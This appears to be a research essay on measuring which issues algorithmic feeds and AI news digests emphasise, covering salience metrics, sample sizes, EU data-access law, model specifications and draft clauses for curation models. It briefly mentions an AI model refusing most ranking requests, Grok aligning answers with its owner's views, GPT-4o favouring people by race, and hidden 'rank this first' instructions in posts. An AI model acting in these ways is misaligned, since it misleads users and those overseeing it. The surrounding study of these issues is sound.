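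This formula is a convention and may not match how people read. In the Reddit experiment, moving a post from the top to between sixth and tenth place cut its chance of selection by about a third, while the formula cuts its weight by about two-thirds. The formula also gives the 400th post a weight of 0.12, although hardly anyone scrolls that far. Researchers who can record which posts people viewed should use those records instead of the formula. Others can stop counting where most users stop scrolling, and report the results with and without weights.

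Chatbot answers have no posts to count, so researchers count mentions of issues. These counts are difficult to compare between products. Damião and colleagues searched the full text of the chatbots' answers but only the headlines and web addresses of the search results, so some of the differences they found may come from this difference in method.

### A worked example

The table uses invented figures. The feed's shares weight each post by its position, while the pool's shares count every post equally because the system has not ranked the pool yet.

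| Issue | Candidate pool | Feed | Ratio to pool | News coverage | Ratio to news |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | 30% | 25% | 0.83 | 24% | 1.04 |
| Health | 25% | 15% | 0.60 | 14% | 1.07 |
| Immigration | 15% | 27% | 1.80 | 30% | 0.90 |
| Climate | 10% | 5% | 0.50 | 6% | 0.83 |
| Other | 20% | 28% | 1.40 | 26% | 1.08 |

The total variation distance summarises the whole comparison in one number. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between two agendas, where 0 means that they are identical and 1 that they have no issue in common. For the feed and the pool it is:

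(0.05 + 0.10 + 0.12 + 0.05 + 0.08) / 2 = 0.20

A fifth of the feed would have to cover different issues to match the mix of issues in the pool, but only 4% would have to change to match the mix in the news.

Immigration's share of the feed is 80% higher than its share of the pool and 10% lower than its share of the news. Both results are correct, because immigration made up a smaller share of users' posts than of newspaper coverage, and the ranking raised it to near the newspapers' level. Whether someone calls this distortion depends on whether they think a feed should reflect what its users post or what editors publish.

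The choice of categories also affects the numbers. If "other" is mostly entertainment, one could leave it out and measure immigration's share of posts on public issues. That share is 18.75% in the pool and 37.5% in the feed, a ratio of 2.0 instead of 1.8. Merging immigration and climate into "other" would lower the distance from 0.20 to 0.15, because climate's loss would cancel part of immigration's gain.

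Ratios are unstable for rare issues. An issue that rises from 0.1% to 0.4% of a feed has a ratio of 4, but a user would see only about one extra post in every 330. Morosini and colleagues therefore also subtract the reference share from the feed share, which works even when the reference share is zero. In the example, immigration gains 12 percentage points and climate loses 5.

Chance alone makes the distance positive. If a system filled a 20-post feed by drawing at random from the pool above, the distance would average about 0.17. With 1,000 random posts, it would average about 0.02. Researchers should therefore combine many feeds before calculating the distance, or compare each feed's distance with what random draws would produce.

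A large number of posts can also give false confidence, because posts in one person's feed resemble each other. Suppose researchers collect 100 posts from each of 100 accounts, and the correlation between posts in the same feed is 0.1. Their 10,000 posts then contain about as much information as 917 independent ones:

10,000 / (1 + 99 × 0.1) ≈ 917

*Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (2026) cites audits that avoid this mistake by calculating one figure per account before running any statistical tests.

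### Choosing the reference agenda

| Reference agenda | What the comparison measures | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate pool | The effect of ranking alone | Usually only the platform has it |
| Chronological feed | The combined effect of ranking and adding strangers' posts | The algorithm may have influenced whom people follow |
| News coverage | How far the feed departs from editors' choices | The result depends on which outlets one includes |
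| Public priorities | The gap between what people see and what they call important | The feed may already have changed those priorities |
| Real-world indicators | Whether attention follows events | Issues have no common unit |

Outsiders often use the chronological feed as a baseline because they can collect it themselves. But Morosini and colleagues point out that X's two feeds draw on different pools of posts, so the ratio between them cannot isolate the effect of ranking. Their test accounts also followed accounts from a page of X's suggestions. If those suggestions favoured accounts that post about immigration, both feeds would contain more immigration posts, and the ratio might not reflect the increase. A chronological feed also gives more space to accounts that post often, whatever they post about.

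Public priorities seem the most democratic baseline for judging a feed's coverage, but the feed can change them. If it doubles its immigration coverage and people come to worry about immigration twice as much, the ratio of coverage to concern returns to where it started, and the feed looks balanced again. A survey from before the change avoids this problem but becomes outdated when something important happens. Surveys also measure what people worry about, which may leave out things they need to hear about, such as a new disease that no one has yet named in a poll.

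Real-world indicators can't show what share of a feed an issue deserves, since nobody knows how many posts a burglary should get compared with a rise in unemployment. They work better for tracking one issue over time, as in the earlier example of crime news that quadrupled while recorded crime stayed level, although one unusually shocking case could also explain that rise.

No reference agenda is neutral, so it makes sense to report at least two and choose them before seeing the results. The candidate pool is the best reference for testing a change to a ranker, because the comparison then excludes changes in what people post.

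### Collecting the data

Researchers once got much of their data through tools the platforms provided. *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026) recounts that X ended free access to its research interface in 2023 and that Meta closed CrowdTangle, its tool for tracking posts, in 2024. The published code for X's feed, described earlier, doesn't show how much of each issue users see. Researchers therefore have to collect feeds themselves or request the data.

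Automated test accounts let researchers control who the user is. Morosini and colleagues ran 1,120 on X for 24 days in November 2024. GPT-4o played 14 invented people, each with 80 accounts, and decided in character whether to like each post, follow its author, open the replies or ignore it. Of each person's 80 accounts, 20 had a standard profile, 20 differed from it only in age, 20 only in gender and 20 only in location. Because all 80 followed the same description of the person, the researchers could attribute differences between these groups to how X treats the profile.

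On average, changing the profile had almost no effect on the types of content measured, but for some of the invented people it had clear effects, in different directions. An audit of issues that looked only at averages could miss similar effects. If a feed showed older conservatives more about immigration and older liberals less, the average for older users might not change.

Researchers can use test accounts to measure the real ranker, but not the behavior of real users. Morosini's accounts were new, and their instructions encouraged them to act on at least one post in five, which is probably more than most people do. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026) adds that audits have often relied on oversimplified user profiles and focused on the United States and English-language data.

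Browser extensions can record what people see. Gauthier and colleagues used one on X to save both feeds for the same person, which gave each participant their own reference agenda. But only 784 of the 6,043 people who completed the first survey ran the extension then, even though the researchers paid $2 for it. People who agree to run an extension may differ from those who refuse, and a desktop extension misses what people see on their phones.

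In data donation, people download their own records from a platform and give them to researchers. The records can include phone use and go back years, but they often list only what someone watched or clicked. Researchers can't tell from a list of watched videos whether a user watched few climate videos because the app offered few or because she skipped them.

### Article 40 in 2026

In the European Union, researchers can also use Article 40 of the Digital Services Act to request data from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population. In August 2026 the European Commission added Reddit to the list of covered services as a platform and ChatGPT as a search engine (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). Many people use ChatGPT for news.

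Article 40 of the DSA gives researchers two ways to get data from platforms. Under paragraph 12, they can ask the company for data that is already public, such as posts and their like counts. The Commission has enforced this obligation against X in a decision that included a €120 million fine, according to Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA*. Public data doesn't show which of the available posts a feed showed people.

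Paragraph 4 covers data that is not public. The Weizenbaum Institute, a German research centre, lists personalised recommendation histories and internal documents as examples. A team studying salience could ask for a random sample of feed requests, with the candidate pool, the final order and the posts each user viewed. This sample would give the team the reference agenda that outsiders usually lack. National regulators decide on these applications, and the Irish regulator does so for most large platforms. According to the European Commission (2025), applicants must belong to a research institution, study systemic risks or the measures against them, and publish their results free of charge. Those risks include harm to civic discourse and elections, so a study of agenda-setting could qualify.

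This route has produced no data so far. The portal for applications opened in October 2025, and regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Regulators had still approved none by mid-September, according to a keynote by the social scientist Katrin Weller that Bruns (2026) reports in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*.

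*If at first you don’t succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) describes a rejected application for TikTok data on paid political content, including reports of posts and internal moderation guidelines. The team applied on the day the portal opened. Almost four months later, the Irish regulator told them that they had failed five of seven conditions. They had not justified the data and time periods well enough, nor shown that their security was sufficient. They had also failed to prove that they were eligible researchers because their documents were in the wrong language, although they worked full time at two universities. They advise treating the application as a legal procedure and involving the university's lawyers and security staff from the start.

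A request for candidate pools would probably raise even harder privacy questions, since a pool shows whom a person follows and what the platform has inferred she likes. For now, test accounts, extensions or donations are the practical options for anyone who needs results within a year.

### From exposure to effect

*Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* recommends that outside audits report only cautious, correlational conclusions. That is too strict for an audit like Morosini's, which randomly assigned profiles and so could show how a profile changes what X serves. Random assignment is also the best way to find out whether exposure changes people's priorities. Gauthier's experiment is a good model if researchers also count the posts on each issue in both groups' feeds. If one group's feed has 12 percentage points more immigration posts, and the share of its members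 who later name immigration as a top problem is 3 points higher, then each extra point of exposure raised that share by about a quarter of a point.

The number of people required depends on how much their answers vary. Gauthier's published confidence interval implies that scores for Republican priorities had a standard deviation of about 35.4 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference at the usual 5% significance level, a study needs this many people in each group:

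2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 35.4² / 5² ≈ 786

Gauthier and colleagues had 626 and 580 people in the two groups that started on the chronological feed, which gave them about a 69% chance of detecting a true effect of 5 points. For a yes-or-no question, the number of people needed depends on the starting percentage. Detecting a rise from 10% to 15% takes about 680 people per group, while detecting a rise from 40% to 45% takes about 1,530.

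Real studies need more people than the formula gives. Suppose 15% of each group use the other group's feed. A 5-point effect of the feed then appears as 3.5 points, and the required sample doubles to about 1,600 per group. If 18% also drop out before the final survey, as in Gauthier's experiment, the researchers must recruit nearly 2,000 per group.

Asking people about their priorities both before and after the experiment further reduces the number of participants needed. If the two sets of answers have a correlation of 0.6, adjusting for the first set cuts the required sample by 36%. Gauthier's team asked only afterwards. However, asking beforehand may draw people's attention to the issues.

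A platform can also use a staggered rollout, introducing a new ranker in some regions before others. Suppose the share of people who name immigration as an important issue rises from 12% to 17% in regions with the new ranker, and from 12% to 14% in regions without it. The 2-point rise would probably have happened everywhere anyway, so the estimated effect of the ranker is 3 percentage points. This works best if the platform picks the order of regions at random. If it starts with the capital, a protest there could look like an effect of the ranker. With only six regions, one unusual region could determine the result, however many people the survey reaches.

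Platforms constantly run randomised tests of new features, and Bruns notes that researchers have requested the records under Article 40. Those records would show how each change affected what users saw, but rarely how it affected which issues they thought important, because platforms have little reason to ask users about the country's problems.

When researchers can't run a randomised experiment, they can survey the same people repeatedly and record their feeds between surveys. If concern about immigration rises mainly among people whose feeds had shown more of it the week before, the feed becomes a more likely cause. However, people who were starting to worry may have clicked on more immigration posts, leading the algorithm to show them more. Interviewing new people each time is cheaper but less precise. With two separate polls of 1,000 people, a rise from 12% to 14% could be due to chance.

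### Tests with simulated users

Researchers can test a new ranker on simulated users, which are language models that play the part of people, before they expose anyone to it. Morosini's agents browsed the real X, but in a full simulation the researchers also build the feed.

Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, tested ways of drawing attention to news with 13,835 simulated users. In each of 20 rounds, an agent received a feed of 40 real posts from X and decided which to like, repost or comment on and whom to follow. Some agents' feeds had two news posts added at random positions, and others had the same two posts in first and third place. Moving the posts from random positions to first and third raised the agents' reactions to news from 0.23 to 1.62 per round, about a sevenfold increase.

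Li and colleagues compared how their agents responded to added news with the results of an experiment on real people. The two effects went in the same direction and were of similar size relative to the amount of news added. The researchers did not compare the effect of position with human data, and there are reasons to doubt that it holds for people. With the news at the top, 41% of the agents' actions were reactions to news. People favour the top of a feed partly because they stop scrolling, but each agent received all 40 posts at once, so its preference for the top may come from how the model handles the start of a long list.

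Simulations are most useful for measuring exposure. A company could run its old and new rankers on the same 10,000 simulated users and compare the share of content each ranker shows them on each issue. Within hours, this would reveal whether a new instruction had halved climate news. The company could also test extreme cases, such as a user who replies angrily to every post about immigration. The results depend on how realistically the simulated users behave, but a large shift would be a good reason to investigate before release.

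Simulations with language-model agents can't show whether real people would change their priorities. When an agent names the country's most important problem, its answer is the model's prediction of what the person it simulates would say. The agent also has no job, neighbours or other sources of news to compete with the feed. If the ranker and the agents use the same model, they may favour the same content.

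Simulated answers are also a poor basis for planning an experiment on people. Li and colleagues cite evidence that language models' answers vary less than people's. If the agents' scores had a standard deviation of 20 points instead of 35.4, the formula above would give 251 people per group instead of 786, and an experiment of that size would probably miss a 5-point shift.

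## What do current model specifications and laws say about what gets attention?

A model specification is a developer's written statement of how its model should behave. The published ones contain detailed rules about opinions, such as when a model may take a side, but very little about which issues it should raise. European law addresses this more directly by requiring large platforms to explain how they rank content and to assess the effects on civic discourse, though it doesn't prescribe any particular ranking.

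Suppose the first of five stories in a morning digest is always about immigration and the other four never are. Every story is accurate and fair to both sides. As in the earlier five-post feed, immigration makes up 20% of the digest by simple count and 34% by position. If it makes up 15% of news coverage (an invented figure), the amplification ratio is 1.3 by simple count and 2.3 by position. No single digest looks odd, because immigration is sometimes the main story of the day. But if immigration led the digest in proportion to its coverage, it would come first on four or five days a month instead of thirty.

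Whether this breaks a rule depends mainly on why the model chose the lead. It may have picked up a preference in training or followed an instruction from the company that runs the digest.

### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human values to use good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT, as the Spec now calls the model, can take a side when asked but should otherwise approach questions objectively. Most of the rules are defaults that users and developers can change.

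The version that OpenAI (2025) published a year earlier came closer to a rule on emphasis. Under the heading "Don't have an agenda", it banned the model from steering users in pursuit of its own aims, including through "selective emphasis or omission of certain viewpoints". The model also had to divide attention among the views on a topic according to how widely they are accepted and how strong the evidence is. Both rules concern viewpoints within a topic, so a digest that quotes both sides of the immigration debate satisfies them even if it never mentions pensions.

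In a section of the 2025 text titled "No topic is off limits", OpenAI reasoned that refusing to discuss a controversial subject is itself a kind of agenda. This rule stops the model from avoiding a subject, but gives it no reason to bring up one that nobody has asked about, such as pensions.

These rules probably still apply in some form, because Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them similar in philosophy and practice. If they do, a preference for immigration that the model picked up in training would probably not break them, because they prohibit attempts to steer. A preference that always works in the same direction arguably amounts to an agenda, but the 2025 text does not settle this.

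The new Spec adds a subsection on context that is relevant to personal digests. It covers how conversations and memories should inform the model's understanding of what someone wants, as Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports. According to Mowshowitz, the model should use a person's history without overgeneralising from it. A digest that led with immigration every day because the reader once asked about a visa would go against this advice.

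### When the operator orders the lead

Suppose a company builds the digest on OpenAI's model and instructs it to put immigration first. The Spec ranks instructions by authority, with OpenAI's fixed rules at the top, then OpenAI's other instructions, then the developer's, then the user's. Mowshowitz reports that this chain of command is fundamentally unchanged. In the 2025 version, objectivity was a default that developers could override. In one example, a developer told the model to answer from the viewpoint of someone who opposes affirmative action, and the model complied even though the user might not know about the instruction. A developer who can order one-sided answers can presumably also order the digest to lead with immigration.

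One of OpenAI's two reasons for this latitude, given in the 2025 text, is that developers who impose overly restrictive rules on users will be "less competitive in an open market". This reasoning applies to restrictions that people notice, such as a chatbot's refusal to discuss their medication, but not to subtle emphasis.

The other reason is stronger. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* argues that if models obeyed only the instructions OpenAI considered good for society, the company would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". A model that refused to lead with immigration would similarly have to judge for itself which issue should come first. If millions of people used the model, that judgment could affect the public agenda more than one developer's instruction would.

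OpenAI holds itself to a stricter standard in ChatGPT. In March 2026 it committed not to use its own hidden instructions to deliberately compromise ChatGPT's objectivity, and not to optimise for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit the user. The same order to lead with immigration would therefore be acceptable in a customer's app but would probably breach this commitment in ChatGPT's own morning digest, Pulse. The breach isn't certain because OpenAI has defined objectivity mainly in terms of viewpoints.

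The Spec's red lines, which Mowshowitz found unchanged, also apply to customers. They prohibit using the models, in a targeted way or at scale, to manipulate people or erode participation in civic processes. The company might cross this line if it ordered the immigration lead to swing an election, but not if it did so because its readers like immigration stories. The digest could be identical in both cases, so an outsider would need evidence of the company's motive, such as its emails, to tell which case it was.

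### Ranking other people's posts

The 2025 Spec had no section on ranking content for an audience, and the additions OpenAI announced in October 2026 concern context, oversight, human agency and social norms. A company that uses GPT to rank a feed therefore has to rely on general rules written mostly for conversations.

Some of these rules suit ranking well. Text inside a post has no authority over the model, so a hidden instruction such as "rank this first" should have no effect. The 2025 version also had a fairness rule, which developers could not override, against favouring people by demographic traits when helping with decisions, unless there was a legal or contextual reason. In OpenAI's example, two identical proofs should get the same mark whether the student is called Mike or Maria. On a plain reading, GPT-4o broke this rule when it favoured missing people labelled "Black" in the newsroom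 experiment. The rule also seems to forbid rating an identical article higher because of the outlet's name, although an outlet's record, unlike a student's name, can be relevant.

The rules on steering fit much less well, because they protect "the user". When a platform sends the model 50 posts and gets back an ordered list, the model interacts only with the platform's software. The person scrolling through the feed, whose priorities might change, isn't in the conversation. OpenAI acknowledged in the 2025 text that a model used this way cannot determine whether a separate end user exists, or how its output relates to what that person sees. The honesty rule did extend to third parties, but a ranked list of accurate posts contains no false statement.

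### Anthropic's constitution and its test for balance

Anthropic's equivalent for its model Claude, *Claude's constitution*, relies more on judgment. The company published it in January 2026 and treats it as the final authority on how Claude should behave. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action. Its guidance on politics again concerns opinions. By default, Claude should give balanced information on contested questions, use neutral terms and generally keep its own opinions on divisive issues to itself.

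The constitution's broader honesty standard counts it as deception if Claude deliberately creates a false impression through selective framing, even if every statement is true. Claude would breach this standard if it led with immigration to make readers think that a stable situation was getting worse. Leading with immigration out of a habit picked up in training would not be a breach, because the standard depends on intent.

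Anthropic also warns in the constitution that copies of one model make highly correlated choices, so consistent mistakes compound. This is the same problem as the shared errors in the earlier comparison of rankers, though Anthropic does not turn it into a rule about topics. Even with good judgment, Claude can't know that immigration has led the digest for thirty days if it writes each one in a fresh conversation without access to the previous ones.

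Anthropic also tests Claude for political even-handedness, using prompts that cover hundreds of political stances. It wants Claude to treat competing viewpoints "with equal depth" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). In results from November 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was more even-handed than GPT-5 and Llama 4 and performed about as well as Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. All of these models now have successors.

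The test compares a model's responses to requests from opposing political sides. Each request already names its subject, so a model could get a perfect score and still list immigration first every time someone asks for the day's news. To detect that, a tester would have to ask an open question, such as "What happened today?", on many days and count how often each subject comes up in the answers.

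### xAI's prompts for Grok

The prompts that xAI publishes for Grok include rules about sources. *xAI updated Grok to be more ‘politically incorrect’* reports that in July 2025 the company added an instruction to answer questions about current events by "finding diverse sources representing all parties". The same update told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased. Two months earlier, xAI had only told Grok not to defer automatically to mainstream authorities or media, according to Fortune (2025).

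Such wording could change which issues get attention without naming any of them. If Grok discounts newspapers and looks for "all parties" among posts on X, its answers may include more of what activists raise and less of what editors raise, as X's algorithmic feed did in the 2023 experiment. Nobody appears to have tested whether the July wording had this effect. The immigration digest would comply with the wording either way, because it draws on sources from both sides.

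After Grok had looked up xAI's views to align its answers with them, xAI added a line to its prompt requiring responses to come from independent analysis and not from the stated beliefs of Elon Musk or xAI, as the programmer Simon Willison recorded. That line might cover some choices about which issues to emphasize. Grok would go against it by leading with immigration because Musk often posts about it, but not by doing so because of its own analysis.

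It is also unclear whether these prompts are still in use. In September 2026, the public page of xAI's account, now called SpaceXAI, showed that the code for X's feed had been updated that month but the Grok prompts had not been updated since 18 November 2025. Either the company had not changed the prompts for ten months or it had stopped publishing the changes. The published history was already incomplete, since Willison found that it lacked a line xAI blamed for Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025.

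### Platforms' own principles

Platforms write rules about topics, but the rules are broad. In February 2024 Meta announced that Instagram and Threads would stop recommending political posts from accounts people didn't follow, unless users opted in. It reversed this in January 2025. The rule covered all political posts and set no balance between issues such as immigration and pensions. Such rules are also a weak constraint, because the company that writes one can withdraw it whenever it likes.

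### The Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act's definition of a recommender system includes software that determines "the relative order or prominence of information displayed". Under Article 27, online platforms, except those run by small companies, must explain the main parameters of these systems in plain language in their terms and conditions. They must include the most significant criteria, the reasons for their relative importance and any options users have to change the parameters.

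If a platform ran the digest and disclosed that immigration always comes first, it would comply with Article 27 and could keep ranking stories that way. If it promised "the most important news" while a hidden instruction put immigration at the top, it would probably be in breach, because it would have left out the criterion that determined the top story. A preference the model learned in training is harder to judge, because the platform may not know about it and so couldn't disclose it.

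Article 38 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms and search engines to offer at least one version of each recommender that does not use profiling, the automated analysis of personal data to predict things such as someone's interests. This helps people who don't want a feed based on their past behaviour. It doesn't affect a digest that is identical for all readers, because that needs no profiling, yet this is the kind of digest whose emphasis adds up across the whole audience.

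Articles 34 and 35 of the EU's Digital Services Act apply most directly to what gets attention. Very large services must assess the risks their systems pose to civic discourse, elections and media pluralism, among other things. They must do this every year and before they launch a feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. They must then take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to reduce the risks, which can include changing a recommender. The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide turnover.

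An operator whose digest led with immigration every day would breach these articles only if it failed to assess the effect or to act on a serious risk. The Act does not define how much attention to one issue is too much, and the operator could reply that the digest reflects what many voters name as a top problem. A regulator would first have to choose and defend a reference agenda to compare the digest with, and it would need the kind of internal data that researchers are still trying to get under Article 40.

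Parts of the law also may not apply to chatbots. ChatGPT has counted as a very large search engine since August, and the extra duties start four months after the Commission notifies the company, so around December. Articles 34, 35 and 38 cover search engines, but Article 27 covers only platforms. OpenAI could also argue that Pulse is not part of a search engine, because it chooses its subjects without a query. Pulse could therefore have fewer duties than a list of search results, even though it is the service that most resembles a front page.

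The Commission has investigated feeds under the articles on risk. It opened a case against TikTok in December 2024 over risks to elections, after Romania's presidential vote. In January 2026 it widened an investigation of X to cover its recommender systems, including the switch to one based on Grok. Opening a case does not establish a breach, and neither announcement set a limit on any issue's share of a feed. The Commission has also fined X, but over other duties.

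### Neutrality rules for the US government's own models

In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that set two principles for language models that federal agencies buy: truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Under the neutrality principle, developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's output unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order concerns government purchases, so it does not cover a digest sold to the public. The administration may have changed the details since.

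If an agency bought the digest for its staff, the order would not cover a preference the model had picked up by accident, because that preference would not be intentional. It would cover a deliberate instruction to lead with immigration only if the choice of subject is a partisan judgment. That is arguable where one party campaigns mainly on immigration, but the order refers to judgments, and a list of accurate, balanced stories doesn't openly express any. Even if the order did cover the instruction, the developer could comply by showing the instruction to staff, without changing the lead story.

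## What should a specification for a curation model say about salience?

A specification for a curation model should name the standard that decides which issues come first, in terms that outsiders can test. If it leaves this out, the model will still favour some issues, because a feed has limited places and every post about crime takes one that a post about pensions could have had. Ovadya and Thorburn (2023), in *Bridging Systems*, call this "attention allocation" because people can look at only a small fraction of what is available.

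Rules against bad content do not determine how to rank what remains. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) points out that a ban on false news gives no guidance on which true stories to select. Chronological order comes closest to avoiding the choice. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Communicative Justice and the Distribution of Attention*, the philosopher Seth Lazar grants it one clear advantage, that nobody has to judge the merits of different posts. But he objects that it leaves users to do the filtering and gives up the chance to direct many people's attention to the same problem.

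### Which standard should decide the order?

Most feeds choose content based on what users do. Helberger (2019), in *On the Democratic Role of News Recommenders*, sets out the best defence of this, drawn from liberal theories of democracy. On this view, citizens decide for themselves what they need to know, so a feed full of cat videos is fine if it reflects their free choice. The main objection is that people's choices while scrolling differ from the ones they would make with more information, better options and more self-control. Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models ... Should Be Used to Enhance the Digital Public Sphere*, call what people would choose under those better conditions their considered preferences. They add that users cannot express some wishes through clicks. For example, someone who wants her country to have a better-informed debate about pensions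 cannot show that by liking a post.

A model could follow users' stated wishes instead. Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues propose a recommender that keeps a plain-language description of what each user wants. Users could read and edit this description, and ask the recommender why it showed them something. *Frontier AI Ethics* (2024) describes similar agents, called Attention Guardians, that learn people's values by discussing them. Such systems take effort to use, and few people use the controls that feeds already offer. More seriously, users cannot ask for news of an event they have not heard about, and if they ask for "anything important", the model has to decide what qualifies.

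Another option is to mirror public priorities. The Dutch public broadcaster NPO polls thousands of people a day about the public value of programmes they have watched, and its recommender uses the answers as a weight. Meese and Herbertson (2025), in *Civic Ground Truth in News Recommenders*, propose a version that does not depend on who watched what. They planned to collect a month of articles from a popular Australian news site, have a representative sample of Australians rate some of them for personal and public interest, and use a model to predict ratings for other articles.

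Meese and Herbertson had not yet run the survey when they published the plan. Their model would rely on features of headlines, such as how famous the people mentioned are and how emotional or surprising the wording is. A dull headline about water supplies could therefore get a low score even if most readers of the story would call it important. A majority can also overlook a problem that affects only a minority, so Meese and Herbertson want to keep separate profiles for groups with different priorities.

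Operators could instead rely on professional news judgement. Journalists at Swedish Radio label stories that serve its public service goals, and its algorithm uses the labels. *Diversity in News Recommendations* (2020) treats recommendation as an extension of the newsroom's editorial work. Editors can find important stories that the audience would never request, but they also overlook some, as the American coverage of missing people showed. A social network without a newsroom would also have to decide whose professional judgement to copy.

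Ranking by the number of people affected and the severity of the harm is less objective than it seems, because someone has to decide how to compare different harms. Suppose one story reports a £30 charge on each of 2 million households and another a fire that killed 12 people. The charge costs £60 million in total. If the operator counts a death as equivalent to a loss of £2 million, the charge ranks first, but at £10 million, the fire does. Severity also doesn't measure whether readers can do anything about the harm. A rule that Jonathan Stray proposed in 2012 partly addresses this by showing people a story if it interests them, affects their lives or gives them a chance to help others. Ten years later, Stray and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet turned such ideas into effective algorithms.

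The last candidate, diversity, covers several different standards. Vrijenhoek, Möller and colleagues (2020), in *Recommenders with a mission*, derive rules from four theories of democracy:

- The liberal recommender follows each user's interests.
- The participatory one may show people different articles but gives everyone the same topics.
- The deliberative one concentrates on topics at the centre of public debate and presents many opinions on each.
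- The critical one gives more space to marginalised groups.

They consider none of these better than the others and leave the choice to the media company. Lazar's essay supports the participatory rule by arguing that people can hold the powerful to account only if they know many others are looking at the same problem.

A specification that promises only "diverse content" could mean any of the four, or none. *Leveraging Media Frames to Improve Normative Diversity in News Recommendations* (2025) distinguishes diversity that serves democratic goals from simple variety, which a feed could achieve with ten unrelated pieces of celebrity gossip. *Algorithmic News Diversity and Democratic Theory* (2022) argues that research on news recommenders wrongly neglects agonism, which treats conflict as a normal and valuable part of politics. Agonism is relevant to bridging, the standard Ovadya and Thorburn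 favour, which rewards content that builds understanding across divides. If few posts about immigration appeal to both sides, a bridging feed may show little about it. Ovadya and Thorburn acknowledge that one bridging signal, approval from opposing groups, could favour cat memes, and that opposing sides can also agree on a prejudice.

The user's stated wishes seem the best default for a personal feed, with a small, visible exception for serious matters the user could not have known to ask about. A digest that everyone receives has no single user whose wishes it can follow, so public priorities or professional judgement suit it better.

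### Seven draft clauses

The clauses below could accompany any of these standards.

| Clause | What would show a breach | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| State the standard that decides the order, and the reference agenda | The model often ranks test posts in the opposite order to the one the standard implies | Published research |
| Do not favour causes of the developer or owner | The model prefers stories that help the owner to otherwise identical ones | Extends published research |
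| Keep each major issue's share within a declared range, unless events or the user's choices explain the change | The share leaves the range and the operator cannot point to either | New |
| Tell users when an item appears because of its importance | An item loses its place when testers switch off the importance rule, but it carried no notice | Adapts published research |
| Let users change the mix of issues | Accounts that ask for less crime news see as much as before | Published research |
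| Log every change to the ranking instructions or the model | Results on a fixed set of posts change without a log entry | Extends published research |
| Apply tighter limits to topics the model raises unprompted than to answers | Unprompted topics exceed their own limit, or the operator has set none | New |

The clause on stating the standard follows Helberger, who wants news organisations to explain the editorial logic behind their recommendations so that the public can judge it. People who have read only the published standard could test whether the model follows it by picking 200 pairs of posts that the standard clearly orders and checking how the model ranks them. For example, if an operator claims to rank by the number of people affected, the model should rarely put a single robbery above a change to everyone's pension.

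Helberger also argues for independence from advertisers, political parties and marketing departments. The clause on causes extends this to the AI developer itself, which has its own interests in subjects such as data centres and AI regulation. Testers could write 400 pairs of stories that differ only in which company a proposed law would help. An unbiased model would choose the version that helps its developer about half the time. Chance alone would rarely take the figure outside 45% to 55%, so a result of 60% would be strong evidence of a breach. This test would miss a preference for a whole issue, such as AI regulation over housing, because stories about different issues differ in too many other ways, so the declared range is a better check for that kind of preference.

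Suppose an operator promises to keep every major issue between half and twice its share of news coverage over a month. The digest that always led with immigration would pass by simple count (a ratio of 1.3) but fail when items are weighted by position (2.3), so the operator has to state how it measures share as well as the range. Counting views is better than either method, because otherwise a platform could meet its pensions target with posts that nobody scrolls far enough to see. The operator should also freeze the list of issues and the classifier that labels them. Ovadya and Thorburn warn that updating a classifier effectively changes whatever it measures. To rule out the effect of users' own choices, testers can use accounts with no history and default settings.

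The notice about importance, adapted from Lazar and colleagues' question "Why did you show me this?", might strengthen the agenda-setting effect it is meant to disclose if it reads "important news". In Bryanov's experiment, headlines influenced people's priorities more under the label "top stories" than under "most viewed". Wording such as "shown because this affects your water supply" gives readers a reason they can judge.

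The clause on user control also comes from Lazar and colleagues and from Helberger. Testers should check it by counting posts, because user satisfaction doesn't reliably show whether the controls work. Stray and colleagues cite one study in which controls that did nothing could still increase satisfaction, and another in which users could fail to notice even large effects of working controls.

Ovadya and Thorburn recommend keeping a record of design choices. The log also covers the model itself, because a new model can break a ranking. When Ghasemian and colleagues explicitly asked for partisan videos to rank higher, one recent OpenAI model declined 590 of 600 requests, while the other two models carried them out. Running the same few thousand posts through the system after every change would reveal such differences.

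The stricter rule for unprompted topics should also cover answers to open questions such as "What happened today?", because the model picks the issue there too. If immigration makes up 15% of the news and each day's lead story is chosen at random in proportion to coverage, there is only about a 1% chance that immigration leads on ten or more days out of 30. This calculation treats the days as independent, but big stories often last for a week, so a fair tester would also check how often newspapers led with immigration that month.

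### A crisis that few people click on

In an invented region, 2 million people depend on groundwater. The water level falls every year, and the wells will probably fail in eight years unless people use less water. The subject makes up 1% of local news. A user who sees 20 posts a day would see about six posts on it each month if her feed matched that share.

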